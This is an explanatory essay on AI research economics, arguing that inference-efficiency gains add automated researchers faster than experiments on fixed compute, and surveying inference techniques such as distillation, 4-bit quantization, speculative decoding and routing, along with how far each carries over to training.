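# Inference Efficiency, Training Efficiency and the Balance Between AI Researchers and Experiments

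## Why cheaper inference adds researchers but not experiments

An AI lab that hands its research over to AI systems needs computer chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. The computing power needed for each can fall at different rates, because many engineering advances make it more efficient to run an existing model but may do little for training a new one, which is what most experiments involve.

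Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips and cannot get more for the time being. Half of them run 5,000 automated researchers, one per chip. The other half run 100 experiments at a time, each using 50 chips, so there is one experiment for every 50 researchers. Then the lab's engineers find a way to run the same researchers, at the same quality, on a quarter of the computing power. The same 5,000 chips can now run 20,000 researchers. But the lab can still run only 100 experiments at a time, because training a model takes as much computing power as before, so 200 researchers now share each experiment.

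Training gets cheaper too. If the engineers had also cut the cost of training to a quarter, the lab would be running 400 experiments, again with 50 researchers for each. In a real lab, the number of researchers per experiment depends on which cost falls faster, and by how much.

### Researchers, experiments and final training runs

Training produces a model. A program works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. An automated researcher is a trained model that reads results and writes code, so its work is inference. The computing power a lab uses for this work is its researcher compute.

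Experiments are the training runs and tests that researchers use to find out whether an idea works. To learn whether a new architecture helps, a lab might train one small model with it and one without, then compare them. The computing power for all this is experiment compute. A computation's purpose determines which of the two budgets it belongs to. When a half-trained model answers thousands of benchmark questions, that is inference, but it belongs to experiment compute because it is part of a test. More efficient inference can therefore reduce the compute that some experiments need, which the example of the 10,000 chips leaves out.

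Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, fall outside both budgets. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to final runs. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI counted as final only the run that produced the released version of each model, not the "derisking" runs that prepare for it.

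Automated researchers were a negligible part of lab budgets in 2024, but they are now a significant expense. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's stock of chips had grown a great deal over the same period, so these figures don't show what would happen with a fixed stock.

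An even split of compute between running AI researchers and running their experiments is only a convenient assumption. Outsiders do not know how any large lab divides its chips between the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing data on each input to AI research and lists "No data available" for inference. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that in 2027 a leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments, so the researchers would get 14 to 29 percent as much compute as the experiments.

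*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs track their compute by use, with separate entries for experiments and internal inference. It rates the feasibility as moderate to high, since companies probably already keep close records to control costs. Deciding which use a given job belongs to is harder. A shift toward internal inference, especially relative to the compute that serves outside customers, would be a sign that automation is advancing.

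### Why the hardware stays fixed

We can ignore growth in labs' chip supply and improvements in the chips over short periods because software can change faster. A software change can spread through a lab in days, while more chips require factory capacity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds physical compute fixed, arguing that chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that worry people. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, do the same and call the assumption conservative, since growth in compute would only add to the progress they simulate.

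A new chip that sped up AI researchers and experiments equally would multiply the number of each by the same factor, so the balance between them would not change. Chips designed for inference are an exception, but their effect comes from hardware and needs to be counted separately.

### The ratio of research labor to experiments

Inference efficiency (I) is the amount of research work of a fixed quality that a lab gets from one unit of researcher compute. Training efficiency (T) is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability, so halving that compute doubles T. Both are measured on unchanged hardware. Cunningham and colleagues define "algorithmic efficiency" in nearly the same way as T. In their example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

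The definition of I holds quality fixed, so I measures more than the number of words a chip can produce per second. A model that runs twice as fast but makes so many mistakes that it must do every task twice is no more efficient. Tadepalli also counts better work at the same cost as a gain in efficiency, provided AI could already do the task, because he treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task.

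Now let C be the lab's compute for both jobs together and s the share that goes to researchers. In suitable units:

research labor = I · s · C

experiments = T · (1 − s) · C

Dividing the first line by the second removes C:

research labor / experiments = [s / (1 − s)] · (I / T)

In the example, s is one half, so the first factor is 1. A chip supports one researcher or 1/50 of an experiment, so I is 1, T is 1/50 and the ratio is 50. When I rises to 4, the ratio rises to 200. With Dean's split, the first factor would be between 0.14 and 0.29, so the lab would start with far fewer researchers per experiment, but quadrupling I would still quadruple the ratio. At a fixed split, the ratio changes only when I changes relative to T.

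These growth rates are easier to work with in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, because ratios of growth factors become subtractions. A fourfold rise in one year is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 log points, and a doubling is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The efficiency gap is the growth rate of I minus the growth rate of T. If I quadruples in a year while T doubles, the gap is about 0.7 log points, and the ratio of labor to experiments doubles. If the gap is negative, experiments multiply faster than the researchers available to design and interpret them.

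The formula counts experiments that each train a model to some fixed capability. If a lab makes its experiments larger as its largest models grow, gains in T may go toward larger experiments rather than more of them.

How much the gap matters depends partly on whether it is positive, and published estimates disagree about which of the two rates is faster. It also depends on whether the gap still matters once the lab can change the split. The lab in the example could move 3,000 of the 5,000 chips it uses for researchers to experiments and end up with 8,000 researchers and 160 experiments, 60 percent more of each. Chips can move between uses quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it examined fell by 59 percent within a week, and OpenAI reports that other models took up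 about 85 percent of the decline. Those chips moved from one kind of training work to another, so the episode only suggests that chips could move as readily between researchers and experiments.

Automation itself may widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will speed up research most where verifying results takes few resources. They give optimizing inference as an example, and contrast it with designing new architectures, where verification takes far more. If they are right, automated researchers would be better at increasing their own numbers than at reducing the compute their experiments need.

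### Acceleration on fixed hardware

The balance between researchers and experiments bears on a larger dispute over whether better software alone, without any new chips, could cause a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress. Such an acceleration is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the idea with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, the four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.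 The border between the two outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

This toy model does not include experiments. Every gain in efficiency goes into fitting more researchers onto the chips, so the loop depends on inference efficiency. Forethought addresses the objection that fixed hardware limits how many experiments a lab can run. Its first reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This reply depends on training efficiency, so if training efficiency lags well behind inference efficiency, the reply gets weaker as the number of researchers grows.

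Forethought has other replies that do not depend on cheaper training. Abundant researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, or draw conclusions about large models from small ones. Forethought still lowers its estimate of how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, because hardware is fixed. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. Forethought puts it at roughly 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware and roughly 0.5 to 2 after, so by its own estimates the constraint on experiments is large enough to determine whether progress accelerates.

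Most earlier models could not examine whether more efficient inference adds researchers but not experiments, because they combined all improvements into a single variable called software. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies physical compute by software to get "effective compute," so every kind of algorithmic progress raises the same multiplier. Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same compute, or has gained something equally useful. In their equations, research labor rises in proportion to software while experiment compute stays constant. With their median values, quadrupling labor without adding experiment compute would double the combined research input and, after a discount for duplicated effort, raise the pace of progress by about half. This estimate depends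 on their assumption that labor can substitute for experiments to a considerable degree, which they flag as important.

However, the evidence for their software variable is mostly about training. They estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, then shorten this to six to allow for improvements made after the main training run. Converting these gains into an equivalent number of extra copies reduces the software doubling time to three months. They acknowledge that they do not separate gains in capability from gains in inference efficiency. This shortcut is partly justified because they estimate that doubling training efficiency also cuts the compute needed to run the resulting model by a factor of about 1.4. But that is only half a doubling of inference efficiency, and it excludes improvements that reduce inference compute without affecting training.

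Forethought briefly considers the two rates separately. It finds that efficiency doubles about every eight months for training and about every four for running a model. It judges the first too slow and the second too fast, and uses six months for both, which assumes that the efficiency gap is zero.

Two models from 2026 come closer to the problem, but each leaves out part of it. Tadepalli argues that inference efficiency sets the number of automated researchers, and compares its growth to population growth. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affects the result more than all his other inputs combined. But he acknowledges that his model leaves out compute for experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute and inference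 compute as separate inputs, and note that either could hold progress back if the other inputs cannot replace it. But their measure of efficiency covers only training, so a lab where the compute needed to run a researcher falls faster than the compute needed to run an experiment would look the same in their equations as a lab where both fall at the same rate.

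## Techniques that make a trained model cheaper to run

Inference and training both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but they put the most load on different parts of a chip. As a result, most of the methods that have made inference cheaper do little for an ordinary pretraining run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

### Operations and memory traffic

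A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training needs about 6N per token. As NVIDIA explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. One computes the layer's output and is the only one that inference needs. The other two compute how the error depends on the layer's input and on its weights.

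N includes only active parameters, the weights used to process a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights and use a few of them for each token. The model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Training it on its pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for it to generate 75 trillion tokens.

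Larger models also need more training text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the best amount of text grows in proportion to model size. Under that assumption, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute per token to run, but a hundred times as much compute to train.

Counting operations leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only 3,350 gigabytes per second from its memory, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025). It could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To generate one token for one user from a model with 12 billion weights, all active and stored at two bytes each, the chip needs about 7 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

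When a model generates new tokens, a step called decode, the chip has to read the weights again for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip processes the prompt in an earlier step called prefill. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together and use each weight thousands of times per reading. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

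Pretraining resembles prefill because the text already exists, so the chips can process many long passages at once and arithmetic limits their speed. Techniques that reduce memory traffic therefore help decode a great deal but help pretraining very little.

Attention, the step that relates a token to earlier ones, adds computation that the 2N rule leaves out. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, a server stores numbers for each one in a key-value cache. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip has to read for every new token.

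### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the output of a larger one, the teacher. Each example carries more information than ordinary training text, because the teacher gives a probability for every token that could have come next, while the text shows only the one that did.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained Lightning, a student model with 3 billion active parameters, to imitate a teacher with 12 billion. The teacher processes a passage, and NVIDIA keeps its 128 most likely next tokens at each position. The student then processes the same passage, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. A tenth of the training signal comes from the actual next token, which helps the student learn rare tokens.

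Running the teacher takes more computing power than training the student. The teacher only has to run, so it needs 2N operations per token, or 24 billion, where N is a model's number of parameters. Training the smaller student takes 6N, or 18 billion. Over the trillion tokens that NVIDIA used, the two add up to about 4 × 10²² operations, around 2 percent of the teacher's pretraining compute, calculated the same way.

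In another version, the student writes the text and the teachers supply their probabilities for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialized teachers into one student this way. Storing every teacher's probabilities for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the teachers' last internal states and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

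A smaller model reduces nearly every inference cost because it needs less arithmetic and memory traffic for each token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, credits distillation with most of the fall in inference costs. NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3.5 Super from the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Super scored 51.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, which was higher than Ultra's score even though Super has about 4.6 times fewer active parameters. But Super also received extra training on software engineering, so distillation does not explain the whole result.

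Small models fall furthest behind larger ones on factual knowledge. DeepSeek found that its smaller V4 model, Flash, trailed the larger one, Pro, on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks, but came close on reasoning when given a larger thinking budget.

Distillation can't shorten the pretraining of a lab's largest model, because that model has no larger teacher. It also didn't replace pretraining for NVIDIA's two student models, which had both gone through an ordinary pretraining run before distillation began.

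### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, usually starting from BF16, a 16-bit format. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To fit weights to these values, the format splits them into blocks of 16 and gives each block a scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02 and that weight becomes 6. A weight of 0.047 becomes 2.35, which rounds to 2, so the model uses 0.04 instead.

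Each number takes about 4.5 bits, including the scale factors, so the chip reads about 3.6 times less data than with BF16. Some chips also have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's GB200 multiplies NVFP4 numbers four times as fast as BF16 ones.

Quantizing a finished model takes little compute. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used about 27 GPU-hours on each quantized version. It then recovered some of the lost quality by distilling the original model into the quantized one, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours per hundred training steps. The released 4-bit version kept a median of 99.6 percent of the original's benchmark scores and produced 2.43 times as many tokens per chip on a workload that imitates an AI agent.

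Some losses were larger than the median. The score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 76.9 to 73.8. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, a small share of attempts ran for about 700,000 tokens each without finishing, and average output was 15.7 percent longer than the original model's. NVIDIA left unfinished attempts on that benchmark out of its main figure for output length. Those attempts matter for inference efficiency as defined here, because an automated researcher that runs on like this uses compute without producing research.

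Labs also quantize the key-value cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines a 4-bit cache with an architecture in which several layers share the same entries. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports that 4-bit caches raised peak throughput by a factor of 2.4 to 3.0, while average scores stayed within half a point of those with a 16-bit cache. NVIDIA found little difference in accuracy between 4-bit and 8-bit caches, but released its model with an 8-bit cache because the software for 8-bit caches was more mature. These savings don't apply to pretraining, which doesn't use a key-value cache.

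### Why training needs more precision

The weights of a finished model don't change, so engineers can round them once, measure any loss in quality and correct for it. During training, the weights keep changing by tiny amounts. In the block above, the available values around 0.04 are 0.03 and 0.06, so rounding would erase an update of 0.0001 every time. Labs therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits and make a fresh rounded copy for the matrix multiplications.

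Rounding errors in gradients, the numbers that determine each update to the weights, build up over a long run if they are mostly in one direction. NVIDIA's training recipe therefore rounds gradients at random, so that 2.35 becomes 3 with a probability of 35 percent and 2 otherwise, which is correct on average. Training also uses each table of weights twice, once by rows and once by columns. Rounding the weights separately for each use would produce two slightly different tables, and the gradients would no longer match the model that produced the output. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each square block of weights a single scale factor.

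Even with these precautions, some layers need more than 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 percent of the network in 16 bits, their best recipe completed training on a trillion tokens. The final training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was just under 1.2 percent higher than with 16-bit training. For a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, the difference was about 0.8 percent.

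Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of the recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. So a lab that wants to improve 4-bit training can't rely on short, cheap experiments.

### How far 4-bit training has come

NVIDIA wrote in September 2025 that 8-bit training was widespread and that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits. The loss was less than 1 percent higher than in an 8-bit run for most of training, and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher near the end. The two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 62.58 and 62.62 percent, but the 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding.

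By June 2026, NVIDIA had used the method on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pretraining a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens in 4 bits. To estimate how much this reduced quality, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training, switched the copies to 16 bits and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the copies. This is weaker evidence than a full 16-bit run would give, because most of the copies' training was in 4 bits. NVIDIA again kept the last 15 percent of the network in higher precision, along with several other sensitive parts.

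DeepSeek followed the older practice with DeepSeek-V4, introducing 4-bit weights for the experts only after pretraining, to make the model cheaper to serve. During the later stages of training, the software rounds these weights to 4 bits and then converts them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. When the model is only generating text, the chips use the 4-bit weights directly.

Serving still runs at lower precision than training, but the difference is shrinking. Serving may use 4 bits for both weights and cache, while large training runs use 8 bits or a mixture of 4 bits and higher precision, with a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

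None of these reports measures how much faster 4-bit training makes a whole run, but chip speeds give a rough upper limit. A GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit. If 85 percent of a run's arithmetic speeds up by that much and the rest stays in 8 bits, the run takes 57.5 percent as long as it would entirely in 8 bits, a speedup of about 1.7 times. Attention and communication between chips would reduce the speedup.

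The gain also depends on the chips. DeepSeek notes that on existing hardware, multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers is no faster than multiplying 8-bit numbers by each other. The smaller weights still reduce memory traffic, which speeds up decoding, but speeding up pretraining requires faster arithmetic. On a fixed stock of chips without 4-bit circuits, quantization to 4 bits would therefore widen the gap between inference and training efficiency.

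### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that stand idle while the chip reads weights. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, describe the steps:

1. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all of them in one pass, which requires reading its weights only once.
3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each token with a probability that depends on how likely the two models find it. If the large model considers it at least as likely as the draft model does, the server always accepts it. If the large model gives it a probability of 0.4 and the draft model 0.5, the server accepts it four times out of five.
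4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and takes a replacement from the large model. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

The acceptance rule exactly cancels the draft model's bias, so each possible output is as likely as if the large model had generated it alone, with no loss of quality.

Speculative decoding reduces memory traffic but increases arithmetic. The time per token is the time for drafting and checking divided by the number of tokens accepted. In one of NVIDIA's tests, Nemotron 3.5 Super drafted five tokens per round and gained 4.06 on average, including the one from the large model. The large model processed six positions per round, so its arithmetic per token rose by almost half.

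*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that a model with 285 billion parameters ran 2.67 to 3.77 times as fast with DSpark as with ordinary decoding, and 1.80 to 1.93 times as fast with a simpler drafting method. When DeepSeek used DSpark to serve V4-Flash to its own customers, each user got text 60 to 85 percent faster than with a system that already drafted one token ahead, at the same total throughput.

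Speculative decoding helps less when a chip serves many users at once, because fewer arithmetic units are idle. When *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent on an 8-billion-parameter model, speculative decoding was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding for one request at a time, but slower once the server handled more than 32 together. Mixture-of-experts models can keep the benefit with more simultaneous requests. According to *SPEED-Bench* (2026), arithmetic capacity rarely limits their speed, because each token uses so few of the weights.

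Pretraining has no use for drafts. Every token of the training text is already known, so the chips can process them all in parallel.

### Batching, cached context and separate prefill

Batching means generating tokens for many conversations at once. The H100 in the earlier example takes about 7 milliseconds to read 12 billion weights, whether it produces one token or a hundred. The arithmetic for a hundred conversations takes about 2.4 milliseconds, which fits within that time.

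Batch size is limited because each conversation needs its own cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that memory traffic limits attention at any batch size, because conversations can share each read of the weights but not of their caches. Larger batches also slow each conversation. In NVIDIA's tests on one GB200 with four drafted tokens per round, going from 64 to 128 conversations raised total output by 21 percent but cut the speed of each conversation by 43 percent. A lab could run larger batches for its automated researchers by accepting slower output than customers would.

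Reusing cached context saves arithmetic in prefill. An AI agent works in turns, writing a command and then receiving the result, and each turn adds a little to a long conversation. If the server stores the cache between turns, it only has to process the new text, not the whole conversation again.

DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for prefill in V4.1-Flash. The upper half of the network takes its main cache entries from the middle layer, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. The technique does not reduce pretraining compute, because pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token at every position, and each prediction needs the full network.

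Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share a chip, because a long prompt delays everyone waiting for their next token. NVIDIA compared 11 chips that each did both jobs with 11 chips split into 7 for prefill and 4 for decode. The split group produced 10.3 percent more tokens per chip, and each user got text 61 percent faster, but the wait for the first token rose from 0.49 to 1.12 seconds.

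These three methods can all be used without changing the model's output. They don't help with pretraining, which already uses huge batches and has no decode phase to separate.

### Routing easy work to small models

A lab can also cut costs by giving easy tasks to a small model and keeping the large one for hard tasks. Whether this saves money depends on how often the small model succeeds.

NVIDIA's Lightning and Super models allow a rough estimate of the savings. Lightning has a quarter of Super's active parameters. It solves 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while Super solves 71 percent. Lightning also generates about 10 percent more tokens per task, so its attempt takes about 27 percent as much compute as Super's. If Lightning tries every task first and a perfect check that uses no compute finds its failures, Super runs on only the remaining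 48 percent. The total is about 75 percent of the compute needed to use Super for every task.

Lightning succeeds only 24 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench, and by the same calculation, trying it first would cost 105 percent as much as not using it at all. A lab that could tell in advance which tasks were easy would do better. In practice, checks also add to the cost, and the errors they miss lower the quality of the research.

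Switching models in the middle of a conversation also takes a lot of extra computation, because one model cannot use another's cache. DeepSeek used to give small tasks, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search, to a separate small model, which first had to process the whole conversation. In V4, the main model does these tasks itself, using its existing cache.

Routing leaves the cost of pretraining the large model unchanged, and the lab has to train the small one too.

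### A long agent session before and after

NVIDIA's agent workload shows how the savings combine. A session starts with 51,200 tokens of instructions and background. It then has 20 turns, each with 2,048 tokens of new input and 1,024 tokens of output.

Without reuse of cached context, the server processes the whole conversation at every turn, which adds up to about 1.65 million prompt tokens for 20,480 tokens of output. Reusing the cache lets the server process the background and each new input only once, which cuts prefill by a factor of 17.9, to 92,160 tokens.

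The table below shows the session's cost as a lab adds each technique in turn. One unit is the cost of processing 1,000 prompt tokens with the original large model. The calculation assumes that generating a token costs ten times as much as processing a prompt token, though this ratio varies between servers. It also assumes that distillation divides all costs by 4.6, as the sizes of Ultra and Super suggest, and that speculative decoding divides the cost of generation by 2.5. For 4-bit weights, it uses the factor of 2.43 that NVIDIA measured.

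| Step | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 16 bits, no reuse | 1,649 | 205 | 1,853 |
| Distilled model | 358 | 45 | 403 |
| Reuse of cached context | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Speculative decoding | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 4-bit weights | 8 | 7 | 16 |

The session becomes about 119 times cheaper overall. Multiplying the separate factors (4.6, 17.9, 2.5 and 2.43) would give 500, which is too high because reuse lowers only the cost of prefill, and speculative decoding only that of decode. After reuse makes prefill 17.9 times cheaper, decode accounts for most of the remaining cost, so the total cost falls by a factor of only 6.2.

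Some techniques also use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so one can leave less for another. On a server with batches so large that speculative decoding no longer helps, the session would be only about 70 times cheaper. NVIDIA combined speculative decoding, 8-bit weights and a faster attention program when it used a model to translate training text. Together they made translation only 2.49 times cheaper, about what speculative decoding alone can achieve on a lightly loaded server.

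The starting point matters just as much. A lab that already reused cached context would gain a factor of 19 from the other techniques, rather than 119. It can gain from introducing reuse only once, and several of the other gains also have limits.

Only one step in the example, the move to 4 bits, has a counterpart in ordinary pretraining, where it might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.7 over 8-bit training. Experiments that generate text, such as reinforcement learning, can benefit from more of the steps.

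| Technique | Cost saved | Direct effect on ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Arithmetic and memory traffic, through a smaller model | None for the largest model |
| 4-bit weights | Memory traffic, plus arithmetic on chips with 4-bit circuits | None from quantizing a finished model; up to about 1.7 times over 8 bits if the lab also trains in 4 bits |
| 4-bit cache | Memory space and traffic in long conversations | None |
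| Speculative decoding | Memory traffic in decode, at the price of more arithmetic | None |
| Batching | Repeated reading of the weights | None; pretraining already uses large batches |
| Reuse of cached context | Arithmetic in prefill | None |
| Separate prefill and decode | Time lost when the two share a chip | None |
| Routing to small models | Arithmetic and memory traffic on easy tasks | None; the lab must also train the small model |

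## How far those savings carry over to experiments

The 10,000-chip example assumed that experiments take as much compute as before when running AI researchers takes less. That is nearly right when the savings come from serving techniques and the experiments are ordinary pretraining runs. But a lab can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by finding a smaller design that performs just as well, and smaller models take less compute to train. Many experiments also use a lot of inference, because reinforcement learning, testing and producing synthetic data all require a model to generate text.

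### Smaller models at equal performance

Suppose a new architecture lets a model with 10 billion parameters perform as well as an older one with 20 billion. Running it takes half as much compute per token, and training it takes a quarter as much, because the best amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper put that amount at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the old model needs 400 billion tokens and 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion = 4.8 × 10²² operations, while the new one needs 200 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²² operations.

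In general, training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. If a lab makes the model Z times smaller at equal performance, running it takes Z times less compute and training it takes Z² times less. In log points, inference efficiency rises by ln Z and training efficiency by 2 ln Z, so this kind of progress makes the efficiency gap negative.

The factor Z² is an upper limit because it assumes that the lab cuts the training text along with the model. Many labs use far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on about 2,000 tokens per active parameter. If a lab keeps the amount of text the same when it shrinks the model, training compute falls only by a factor of Z, and the gap does not change.

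Davidson and Houlden reason from the Chinchilla argument that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times more efficient to run. The running gain is twofold if the training gain comes entirely from smaller models, and fourfold if it comes from improvements that speed up training and running equally.

Davidson and Houlden convert training efficiency into running efficiency to check their estimate of the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their main estimate relies on speculative assumptions to convert gains in capability into extra copies of an AI, while the check includes only reductions in the compute needed to run one. They start from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. This would convert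 to between 0.7 and 1.4 for running efficiency, and they choose about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because some techniques mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model, such as distillation, quantization, caching, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model.

No measurement supports the size of that last adjustment, yet it determines which rate is faster. Dividing their results by the original 1.4 gives about 0.7 doublings of inference efficiency for each doubling of training efficiency before the adjustment, and between 0.7 and 1.4 after it, so the gap could be negative or positive. The starting point is also uncertain, since it comes from image classifiers. Epoch AI directly estimated the returns in running efficiency for other kinds of software, and its results range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers.

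### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic per token by about the same proportion in training as in inference, because both use only the active parameters. Nemotron 3 Super, with a tenth of its parameters active, needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token of a dense model of the same total size. The dense model would probably perform better, so the saving at equal performance is smaller.

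*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running different open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Mixture-of-experts models offered the best value over much of the moderate-to-high cost range, while dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. This doesn't prove that the architecture was responsible, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

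Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each expert in a mixture-of-experts model must be a certain size to be useful. Sending tokens to the right experts and balancing the load between them also adds overhead, which is proportionally larger in small systems. If they are right, small experiments benefit less from this architecture than near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the lab's largest training run.

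### Paying for cheaper inference with extra training

A lab can also reduce the compute used for inference by "overtraining", which means choosing a smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends and training it on more text until it performs as well as a larger one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that compute per token then falls in proportion to model size, at least for short texts.

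The usual estimate of how training compute trades off against inference compute comes from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Tadepalli summarizes it as using 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut inference compute by a factor of ten. The trade also works in reverse, since a model with less training can compensate by reasoning longer or making more attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. That estimate draws partly on the same 2023 analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

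*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a newer comparison using reasoning models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the other model needed. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts give 1.2.

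The token count overstates the extra inference compute, because the smaller model uses less compute per token. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about 3.2 times smaller, so 14 times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Conversely, ten times as much training compute would cut inference compute by a factor of about 4.5. At that rate, cutting inference compute by a factor of ten would take about 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute, which is the middle of the 2023 range. This is only a rough check, since it uses one score on one benchmark.

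Overtraining is especially attractive for models that try a task many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla results with a model of *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to find the best way to spend training compute when the compute budget must also cover the attempts. The best choice was consistently a small model trained on much more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, and this remained true after fine-tuning. A lab whose automated researchers make many attempts at problems with checkable answers would have the same reason to overtrain.

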